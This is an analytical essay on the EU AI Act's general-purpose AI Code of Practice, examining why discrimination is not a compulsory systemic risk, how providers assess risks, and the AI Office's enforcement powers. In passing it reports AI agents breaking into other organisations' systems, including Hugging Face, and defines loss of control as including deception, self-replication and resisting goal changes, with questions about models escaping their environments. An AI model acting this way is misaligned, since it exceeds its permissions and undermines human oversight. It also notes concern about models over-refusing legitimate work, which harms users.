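The appeal to other laws is the weakest of the chairs' reasons. CDT found gaps in each of those laws, but the argument would be weak even without gaps, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and makes no exception for those that another law also covers. The drafters kept hacking and weapons on the list even though they are illegal too. Those laws mostly bind the attacker and not the company whose model helped, just as discrimination law mostly binds the employer. The argument about high-impact capabilities is much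 stronger because it comes from Article 3(65) itself.

### The campaign over rights

Rights groups were unhappy with the list well before March. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) called the drafters' priorities "backwards" because discrimination came last, behind dangers for which the group saw little evidence. The group wanted to delete "large-scale", because bias against a small minority might never count as large, and "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. It also asked for new entries on privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The March draft did the opposite on nearly every point.

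CDT responded on 18 March. One of its complaints was that the March draft required "risk tiers" only for the four listed risks. These tiers are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, including one it considers unacceptable. A company therefore had to define an unacceptable level of danger for cyberattacks but not for discrimination. The draft also required outside assessors to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so they did not have to point out that a company had overlooked discrimination.

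A week later some of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, to express "great concern". They included the members who had led Parliament's work on the law (its rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs) and a representative of the Spanish Presidency. According to a summary by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators thought that risks to rights can result simply from large-scale adoption of a model, not only from its high-impact capabilities.

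Spain's role is striking because its Presidency added the high-impact capabilities condition to the draft law in November 2023. The negotiators' account of their intent carries political weight, but courts interpret the adopted text, and a letter written more than a year after the political deal cannot delete a condition from it. According to the joint letter, the negotiators relied on the words about reach and actual or foreseeable negative effects. Those words belong to the market condition in Article 3(65), so they do not settle what "specific to" means.

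The joint letter followed within days. Its signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced AI, also signed. An organisation can want strict testing for weapons and loss of control and still think that companies should have to look for discrimination, so the dispute was not simply between people who care about rights and people who care about catastrophes.

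The signatories argued that many of these harms begin with the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues make the same case, using the example of LAION-5B, a large collection of images for training AI. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and could do so only because the collection was open to outsiders. Most training data is closed, even to firms that later build apps on the model, so the company that trains the model is often the only one able to find and remove such material. This is a good answer to the claim that harms to rights should be dealt with in finished products, at least for harms that start in the training data.

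The new category was only partly "optional", as critics called it. Under the March draft, a company had to select any other systemic risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. But the company decided whether a risk met those conditions, and the drafters wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which compliance staff would have read as permission to wait.

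Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was below the compute threshold, but the Commission could have designated it as a model with systemic risk, and outside testers had reported harmful bias. In their view, the March draft would have let DeepSeek sign the Code without addressing that bias if the company had concluded that the bias was not specific to R1's high-impact capabilities, which would have been easy to argue.

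### Appendix 1 of the final text

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), kept the four compulsory risks but dropped the phrase "for potential consideration". Signatories must now follow a set process to look for other systemic risks, starting from the five interests in Article 3(65). Appendix 1 supplies the material for that process.

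| Part of Appendix 1 | Contents | Where rights appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Types of risk | Five types, matching the five interests, with examples | Fundamental rights are one of the types; the examples include non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 1.2 Nature of systemic risks | Three essential and six contributing characteristics | Not mentioned |
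| 1.3 Sources of systemic risks | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors | Discriminatory bias; disregard for fundamental rights; capabilities that could cause serious and persistent infringements of rights |
| 1.4 Specified systemic risks | The four compulsory risks | In the definition of harmful manipulation |

Rights are more prominent here than they were in March. The March draft listed 13 capabilities that could give rise to systemic risk, none of which mentioned rights. The July text added a fourteenth, the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. It also added "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. The campaign probably contributed to these additions, though the final text does not explain them. The drafters included "discriminatory bias" among the sources of systemic risk in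 December, March and July, even though they took discrimination off the main list.

Part 1.2 pulls in the other direction. Its three essential characteristics restate the conditions in Article 3(65). In March, specificity and significant impact had appeared in a single list with features such as speed. The final text separates the legal conditions from the six contributing characteristics:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier.
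- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

An engineered pandemic fits these characteristics closely. The harm from biased hiring grows with a model's reach and may be hard to undo for the people affected, but it usually builds slowly over many small decisions and involves no attacker. The contributing characteristics are not requirements, and the Code does not specify how many a risk should have. Still, a company that uses them to rank a long list of risks will tend to put safety harms at the top and discrimination near the bottom.

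### The four specified risks

The final text defines the compulsory risks broadly:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop or much more damaging.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals are among the possible causes.
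- Cyber offence covers help with sophisticated, large-scale attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers.

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose definition mentions fundamental rights, and its wording changed in every draft from December onwards. The December entry referred to risks to "fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave election interference as an example. In March the drafters focused on distorted decisions that cause significant harm. They added large-scale fraud and tied the entry to the manipulative techniques that the Act already bans, but they dropped the general reference to rights and only restored it in July. Under the final definition, powers of persuasion, deception and personalised targeting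 could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics".

Protected characteristics are traits such as ethnicity, sex, religion, age and disability. The definition would cover a fraudster's use of a model to pick out lonely elderly people and adapt a story to each of them, provided the targeting was on a large enough scale. It would not cover a tool that quietly ranks older applicants lower, because the tool is not used to change anybody's beliefs or behaviour. The entry therefore does little for people affected by decisions that a model helps to make.

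Rights groups have also worried that the compulsory risks might cover too much. CDT Europe's 2024 submission pointed out that every political campaign tries to persuade, and that vaccine research can look much like weapons research. A model trained to refuse anything resembling manipulation might also refuse to help with a legitimate election leaflet. The final definition partly meets this concern by requiring "strategic distortion", but a cautious company could still train its model to refuse too much. Part 1.1 includes free expression among its examples, so in principle a signatory should also look for damage to it.

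### What "international approaches" support

Article 56 requires the Code to take "international approaches" into account, and the final text cites them as part of the basis for the four specified risks. International support for including those four is easy to find, but support for leaving out discrimination is much harder to find.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say Recital 110 was taken almost entirely from the first action in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Caroli, one of the co-authors, was in a good position to know because she worked on the Act as a European Parliament staff member. The first action lists harmful bias, discrimination and privacy violations alongside weapons and hacking as risks that developers should pay attention to. The drafters of the EU's Code kept some of these items as compulsory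 and moved others elsewhere, a division that did not come from the Hiroshima Code.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes the omission look even odder. The joint letter quotes the report's finding that several harms of general-purpose AI are "already well established", including biased outputs, privacy violations and abusive sexual images. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report and chaired one of the three working groups on the Code's safety part. CDT says the report classes privacy and environmental risks as systemic, and on this basis calls the March draft "an outlier at global level".

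That goes a little too far. The report uses "systemic" in its own sense and does not apply the test in Article 3(65). A scientific survey can call bias a proven harm of general-purpose AI without addressing whether bias is specific to the most capable models. The drafters could accept everything in the report and still keep discrimination off the list for legal reasons. But they could not present the result as an international consensus. In December, when discrimination was on the list, they had named the Hiroshima Code and the interim version of the same report as sources for judging whether a risk was sufficiently recognised.

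### Does a short list focus effort where it counts?

Supporters of a short list argue that it directs scarce expertise towards severe, measurable harms. Expertise is scarce because, under the final Code, 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and evaluators should have a doctorate or comparable experience. If ten more risks were compulsory, companies would have to hire many more such people or test everything less thoroughly. Even CDT Europe accepts that providers will prioritise the risks the Code names, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that the Code should name the risks with the most evidence behind them.

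The point about severity is convincing. A company can correct a biased model and compensate at least some of the people it harmed, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. CDT Europe replied in 2024 that there was little evidence that models added much to existing dangers from weapons or hacking, and Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion". These objections became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A list based only on the evidence of 2024 might well have left companies less prepared for this.

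The point about measurement is much less convincing, because discrimination is easier to test for than loss of control or manipulation, which are both on the compulsory list. Paired job applications are a simple test for hiring bias, and nothing so simple exists for loss of control. Hugging Face argued that persuasion depends too much on context to be evaluated properly at the level of the model. A hiring test on the model alone does not show how an employer's finished tool will behave, but a persuasion test has the same weakness.

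Hugging Face would have organised the list by how harm comes about. One of its groups was careless use of AI in critical settings, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code, or several biased public services that all disadvantage the same people. A safety harm and a rights harm would then have come under one heading, and companies would have been asked to study their common cause. The structure would also have shifted much of the research from developers to independent experts. The drafters did not adopt it, though the examples in Part 1.1 include major accidents and risks to critical sectors.

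The drafters had managed with five entries in December, so a fifth would not have made the list too long to work with. They could also have met their own legal objection by limiting the entry to discrimination made worse by advanced capabilities, such as a model's ability to infer someone's background from the way they write. The need for focus therefore justifies a short list, but it does not explain why the list has only these four risks. That choice depends on the drafters' reading of "specific to" and their judgement that discrimination seldom passes the test.

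### Who accepted the final Code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states' governments, judged the Code an adequate voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. They thereby accepted its four compulsory risks. But under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory that tested for the four listed risks and ignored an obvious fifth could still be in breach of Article 55.

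OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha are among the companies that committed to the Code, according to BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI therefore accepted the same four systemic risks and the same commitment to look for others, but it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

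Meta refused to sign any of the Code. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, says Meta refused because it feared that taking part would harm AI innovation in Europe. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also complained in July 2025 that parts of the Code went far beyond the Act. Rights groups made the opposite complaint, that the Code did less than the Act required. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has not promised to assess the four specified risks or to use Appendix 1 when it looks for others.

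The list can change. In March 2025 the chairs recommended a full review every two years, which would put the first in the summer of 2027. They also recommended a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten large-scale, irreversible harm, but left its details open. Discrimination would hardly ever qualify for an emergency update, so anyone who wants it back on the compulsory list would have to make the case in an ordinary review. Companies would then have to decide whether to sign the new version.

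## How providers must assess listed and unlisted risks

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter agree to put every systemic risk they identify through the same basic procedure. They describe how the harm might happen, test the model, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report the results to the AI Office. Cyber offence always goes through this procedure because it is one of the four specified systemic risks, but large-scale discrimination does so only if the company decides that its model poses a systemic risk of it.

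Suppose a signatory is about to release a frontier model that is good at finding software flaws, and many of the company's business customers plan to build recruitment tools on it. The company has reason to consider both hacking and biased hiring, but the Code treats these risks differently from the start.

### Getting a risk onto the list

Under Measure 2.1, a company must identify cyber offence as a systemic risk even if it believes its model would be of little use to a hacker. For everything else, Samwald and colleagues set out a process in which the company lists risks that might be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which of them are systemic. When it draws up the list, it must consider outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

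Discrimination should at least reach the initial list of risks, because non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw on. But it can easily drop out during the analysis if the company concludes that its model is no more biased than much weaker ones.

Some of the Act's negotiators wanted providers to filter risks less at this step. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argues, by analogy with the DSA, that once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its risks "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance". The final Code still requires signatories to check each risk's link to high-impact capabilities.

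METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template for companies that want to follow the Code, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In the template, the developer chooses additional risks by asking whether they stem from advanced capabilities, could affect society at scale, and would be fast-moving or hard to remedy. The developer then publishes the risks it considered, with its reasons for including or excluding each one.

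The Code requires a signatory to describe to the AI Office how it identifies systemic risks and to keep track of its key decisions, but no measure expressly requires a reason for every risk it rejects. A company could therefore deal with discrimination in one sentence, although a conscientious one would give its reasons.

### The same tests for both risks

If the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to do nearly everything it does for cyber offence. Under Measure 2.2, it develops scenarios for each risk. In a cyber offence scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and locks patient records in several countries. In a discrimination scenario, large recruitment firms build their tools on the model, which infers applicants' ethnic background from their writing and ranks some groups lower.

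The company then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model. For hacking, this might come from incident databases and studies of what rival models can do. For discrimination, the Code's suggestions include surveys and consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

The company must next evaluate the model using methods that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities and tendencies, which in the hacking scenario means matching the skill and tools of a real attacker. In the hiring scenario, it matters more that tests must match how customers will probably use the model. If customers will have it score thousands of CVs automatically, a few questions in a chat window would not be enough. The company therefore cannot skip the test by arguing that bias arises only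 in finished products.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. A company can go without them if it looked early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one it has already assessed. The second exception depends partly on benchmarks, and the new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from minor differences. Comparing benchmark scores works well for hacking, since a model that is worse at finding software flaws is usually less dangerous. But a less capable model is not necessarily fairer, so for discrimination the company would have to rely more on the exception's other requirement, which compares the models' tendencies and safeguards.

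Monitoring continues after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July the AI Office and signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release. Such information would be especially useful for assessing discrimination. In hiring, however, employers and software firms hold most of the records, and the model's provider may never learn who was hired.

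A company has the same duties for both risks, but the Code makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, so the company could spend months assessing hacking and a few weeks assessing hiring. Some assessment methods are also more mature than others. In its announcement about the Code, Anthropic wrote that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing the Code's systemic risks, and that different risks need different methods.

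### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The main formal difference between the two risks is in Measure 4.1, which covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, the company must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework that OpenAI uses for the Code, has three tiers for cyber offence:

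- **Tier 1:** the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3:** it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

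Tiers like these suit discrimination less well, because a more capable model can be less biased. A company could define a tier by the model's ability to infer ethnicity from writing, but that would not show whether the model treats anyone worse as a result. If tiers are unsuitable for an unlisted risk, the Code allows "other appropriate" criteria. For example, the company might require that two groups' chances of reaching a shortlist differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

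It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose testers submit 10,000 equivalent applications from each group, the model shortlists about 30% of them, and the groups' shortlisting rates differ by 1.2 points. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true gap could be as large as 2.5 points. A company that applied the safety margin properly would not treat this model as safely below its limit.

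The alternative criteria also give a company more freedom because the Code does not expressly require them to be measurable, or to include a level that the model has not reached. A company could therefore set a vague standard for discrimination, such as "no unreasonable bias", and the Commission would have to argue that this was not an appropriate criterion. The duty to forecast when models will exceed their current highest tier applies only to risks that have tiers.

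| Step | Cyber offence | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Automatic | Only if the company's own process finds it systemic |
| Scenarios, evidence and tests (2.2 to 3.3) | Required | Required once identified |
| Estimate of probability and severity (3.4) | Required, in numbers or words | Required once identified, in numbers or words |
| Acceptance criteria (4.1) | Measurable tiers based on capability | Tiers or, if these are unsuitable, other criteria |
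| Forecast of reaching a higher tier (1.1) | Required | Only if the company uses tiers |
| Release (4.2) | Only if the risk is acceptable | Only if the risk is acceptable, once identified |
| Model Report (7.3) | Full results | Full results if identified; otherwise a description of the identification process |

Under Measure 4.2, if an identified risk is not acceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company repeats this process until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk "across all identified risks". A finding of serious bias can therefore stop a release, but only if the company has put discrimination on its own list of risks.

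The same decision determines what the AI Office learns. Before release, the company normally sends the office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, this contains the risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, its test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the company has rejected discrimination as a systemic risk at the first step, the report need not contain any test results on it, so the office will find it hard to judge whether the rejection was sound.

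The best evidence on whether bias is specific to the most capable models would be a careful comparison of the new model with weaker ones. But the Code requires rigorous evaluations only for risks the company has already identified as systemic, and at the identification step the company can rely on existing research and what it already knows. A company with no data on bias may therefore find no sign of a systemic risk, in which case the Code does not require it to collect any.

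### Reporting serious incidents

Companies must report serious incidents whether or not the risk was on their list. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, which can be an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Under this definition, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious to count, but an infringement of these obligations need not be.

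The Code sets deadlines based on the definition and adds a category for cybersecurity breaches. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly caused the harm is enough.

| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
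| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the company learns on 10 March that attackers used its model for a serious breach of a bank's systems, its first report is due by 15 March. If it learns on the same day that its model produced unlawful rankings of job applicants, it has until 25 March. The difference is reasonable, since a cyberattack may still be spreading while the company writes its report. In both cases, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

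Incident reporting could lead a signatory to reconsider discrimination after rejecting it as a systemic risk. The signatory would still have to report the unlawful rankings and consider them the next time it identified risks. A serious incident can also be a reason to update the Model Report earlier.

This route works much better for hacking than for hiring discrimination. The bank will notice the attack and call in investigators, who may trace it to a model. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software treated her unfairly, and it may take a court years to establish that an employer broke the law. Even then, the model's provider may not hear about it. The Code asks signatories to look through media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report problems, but these measures don't help if nobody has noticed a pattern of unfair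 rejections.

### Can a rights harm be probability times severity?

Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, which follows the Act's definition of risk. Some legal scholars doubt that this makes sense for rights. A provider can count deaths or stolen money, but it is less clear how to quantify a loss of privacy or dignity.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that numbers can be used to assess risks to rights if the method is chosen carefully. It covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but the Act defines risk the same way for both. The paper examines each part of that definition: probability, severity and the "combination" of the two.

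The probability of harm depends on whether it is calculated for one decision or for many. Suppose each decision by a hiring tool has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously violating someone's rights. If the tool makes 10 million separate decisions a year, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, and the expected number is ten. A company citing the per-decision figure can call the risk tiny while a critic citing the annual figure calls it almost certain, and both figures are correct.

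Providers must also choose how to estimate probability when data is missing. Estimating only from past cases gives an event that has never occurred a probability of zero, while starting from a prior estimate and adjusting it as evidence comes in gives a higher figure. A provider that never checks how its model treats different ethnic groups will have no recorded cases of discrimination, so the first method would put the probability of discrimination at zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this method rewards companies for collecting little data. They call choosing whichever interpretation is most convenient "risk hacking".

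For severity, they suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. Money can measure harm to some rights. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. Money is a poor measure of harm to free expression or democracy, and the Commission wrote in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on rights. But courts regularly decide that one interference with a right is worse than another, and a scale from low to very high can record such judgements.

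The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the results. Gasiola and colleagues object that this can give a very low score to an extreme but unlikely harm. They think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which one judges how bad a harm would be before considering its probability. Their evidence includes the Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions but does not depend on how likely the harm is.

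A severity-first approach suits biological weapons. Its effect on discrimination depends on what the company treats as the harm. One rejected job application might seem minor, and the company could stop assessing the risk before asking how often such rejections happen. Excluding an ethnic group from much of the labour market, however, is a severe harm. The approach therefore protects rights only if the company judges the severity of the combined harm to everyone affected, as it would for an attack.

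In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) prefer to assess these risks through legal argument. They would start with a broad use of a model, such as law enforcement, and divide it into specific uses, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each use, an assessor asks which legal obligations apply and which rights it would advance or set back. When rights conflict, the assessor asks whether the interference is proportionate. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning they hold until a new fact or a stronger argument overturns them.

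This comes closer to how courts reason about rights, and it can reveal that a practice is unlawful even if it affects few people. It is less helpful in showing whether a risk is systemic, because that depends partly on scale. It could also take a lot of work. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that the possible uses of a model with systemic risk include all those of high-risk AI systems and others, so a provider would have to choose which to examine.

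Providers can combine the two approaches. A provider can count the decisions that a hiring tool makes and measure the gap between groups, then use legal reasoning to judge how serious that gap is. The Code allows estimates in numbers, such as a percentage and a sum in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Difficulty in quantifying a rights harm is therefore a poor reason to leave it off the list. Numbers for the specified risks are often no more reliable. Gasiola and colleagues cite the use of AI to create a biological weapon as an event whose probability is especially hard to quantify.

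### Do companies identify any rights risk as systemic?

The public frameworks of three leading signatories do not list discrimination, privacy or any other rights harm as a separate systemic risk. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, covers only the four specified risks. It also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law on catastrophic risks, and its definition of systemic risk covers severe harm, "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Biased hiring could cost applicants more than $1 billion in total, but the losses would come from many separate decisions.

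OpenAI's framework also omits the limited coverage of rights in the Code's specified risks. Its definition of harmful manipulation keeps the Code's reference to democratic processes but drops the references to fundamental rights and protected characteristics.

Providers may not fully assess even the risks on the compulsory list. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and has published no tiers for it, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand. But because manipulation is on the list, OpenAI still has to address it and explain its progress. Its framework does not mention discrimination, which is not on the list.

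Anthropic studies discrimination separately from the risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to its transparency page, updated in July 2026, the framework covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. The page lists "societal impacts like representation and discrimination" among other risks that Anthropic studies and assesses. So Anthropic may well test its models for bias, but a bad result would not by itself trigger the Code's rules on acceptance and release.

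Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has sections on weapons, cyber risks and harmful manipulation, and another on AI research and misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 version, the company built the framework around the capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Bias does not obviously fit such a framework because it is a tendency rather than a capability.

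METR's template shows that a company could include rights without much trouble. It begins by reviewing risks to all five protected interests and lists bias among the tendencies to consider. But its list of relevant capabilities omits the Code's entry on capabilities that could cause serious and persistent infringements of rights.

A company may have considered discrimination for a particular model and ruled it out for good reasons. Outsiders cannot tell, because none of the three frameworks gives such reasons. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, while the AI Office receives fuller versions.

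### What following the Code proves

Under Article 55, providers that follow harmonised standards get a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, this means that the authorities treat a product as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until they are available, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. This gives them weaker protection than the presumption, although some commentators write that signatories of the code benefit from the presumption too.

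Even that protection is limited because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues state in its objectives. The Commission's decision that the Code is adequate makes it an accepted method, but does not certify that a particular company has applied it properly.

For the four specified risks, a signatory that has completed every step has strong evidence that it complied with Article 55. For discrimination, its position depends on how it reached its decision under Measure 2.1. Under the Code, signatories should interpret the appendix on systemic risks in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions. A company that compared its model with weaker ones and found no greater risk of discrimination would have evidence to show the Commission, unlike one that left discrimination out because its competitors had done so.

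## What the AI Office can enforce and what it has pursued

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand the evidence behind a company's decision to leave discrimination off its list of systemic risks. As of 6 December, there was no public sign that it had. The Office had asked developers about security, outside testing, monitoring and copyright, and had repeatedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

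### Powers over model providers

Under Article 88 of the Act, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own cases.

A case will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91. The Office can ask for the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55 and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then risks a fine, as Euractiv explained in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* in August 2026. False or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

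If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August. The Commission can require access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that host it, and can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, if the integrity of the evaluation depends on doing so. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking for ties such as a recent contract with the provider or another AI company.

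The Office could use these powers to fill a gap in the Code of Practice, which lets a signatory rule out discrimination without any data on bias. It could submit thousands of paired job applications to a frontier model and a much weaker one, and check whether bias had grown with capability.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, so the definition of systemic risk limits this power. If a model is no more biased than much weaker ones, the provider can argue that its bias is not a systemic risk. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, but it would be strange if the Commission could have a model withdrawn over a harm that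 it could not order the provider to reduce.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it formally opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding if there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The August regulation does not name fundamental rights here, though they would plausibly count as such an interest.

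Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

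The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, although any step in its investigation interrupts that period. Five years is ample for a hacking incident, which the victim usually notices quickly, but may be barely enough for a pattern of biased decisions that nobody detects until researchers obtain several years of records.

### Who can set the powers in motion

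The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative. Several other groups can prompt it to act, but they do not have the same rights.

| Who | Route | Can it concern a model's systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Qualified alert to the AI Office | Yes |
| Companies that build AI systems on a model | Formal complaint under Article 89 | Yes |
| People who work with a provider | Whistleblower Tool | Yes |
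| National authorities | Request to the Commission | Yes, if they need it for their own tasks |
| Members of the public | Complaint Tool | No, only AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

Any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool, which the European Commission launched at the start of enforcement, but only to complain about providers of AI systems. The Commission created separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on models. Other individuals therefore have no formal way to complain to the AI Office that a model's provider has neglected its duties under Article 55.

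Article 85 gives a broader right to complain, open to anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. These complaints go to national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems but have no power over models. An authority could ask the Commission to step in, but only where that would help with the authority's own work, and Article 88 does not require the Commission to agree.

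Suppose a rejected job applicant suspects that a CV-sorting tool marked her down because of her ethnic background. A small software firm built the tool on one of OpenAI's models. She cannot use the Complaint Tool, because the AI Office does not normally supervise hiring software made by a company other than the model's provider. She can complain to a national authority, but the Act's rules for such software do not apply until December 2027. The software firm could complain about OpenAI, and if that led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the firm, but not the applicant, before closing them.

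The firm may not want to complain on her behalf, because its product depends on OpenAI's model and a complaint about bias would draw attention to its own tool. It has a better reason to complain if OpenAI fails to supply the technical information it needs.

If the applicant had a grievance against ChatGPT itself, she could use the Complaint Tool, because the same company makes the chatbot and the model. Her complaint would still have to concern the rules for AI systems, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A rights group can write to the Office about anything, but a letter does not entitle its author to a decision. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens.

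That leaves whistleblowers and the Scientific Panel as the most promising ways to bring a rights harm to the AI Office's attention. An employee may know that a company dropped discrimination from its list of risks without looking at any evidence, which outsiders could not learn from the published summaries. The panel can alert the Office when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". This part of Article 90 does not specify which interests the risk must threaten, so the panel could issue an alert about discrimination. By early December, there was no public sign that it had issued an alert on any subject.

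### What the Office asked first

The Commission's statement on the start of enforcement listed threats to fundamental rights as an example of large-scale harm, alongside the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess. The first formal requests followed about three weeks later. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. This is consistent with Euractiv's report on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

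Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the requests to ask developers how they protect their models, and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI could steal the models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, she added in a speech on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

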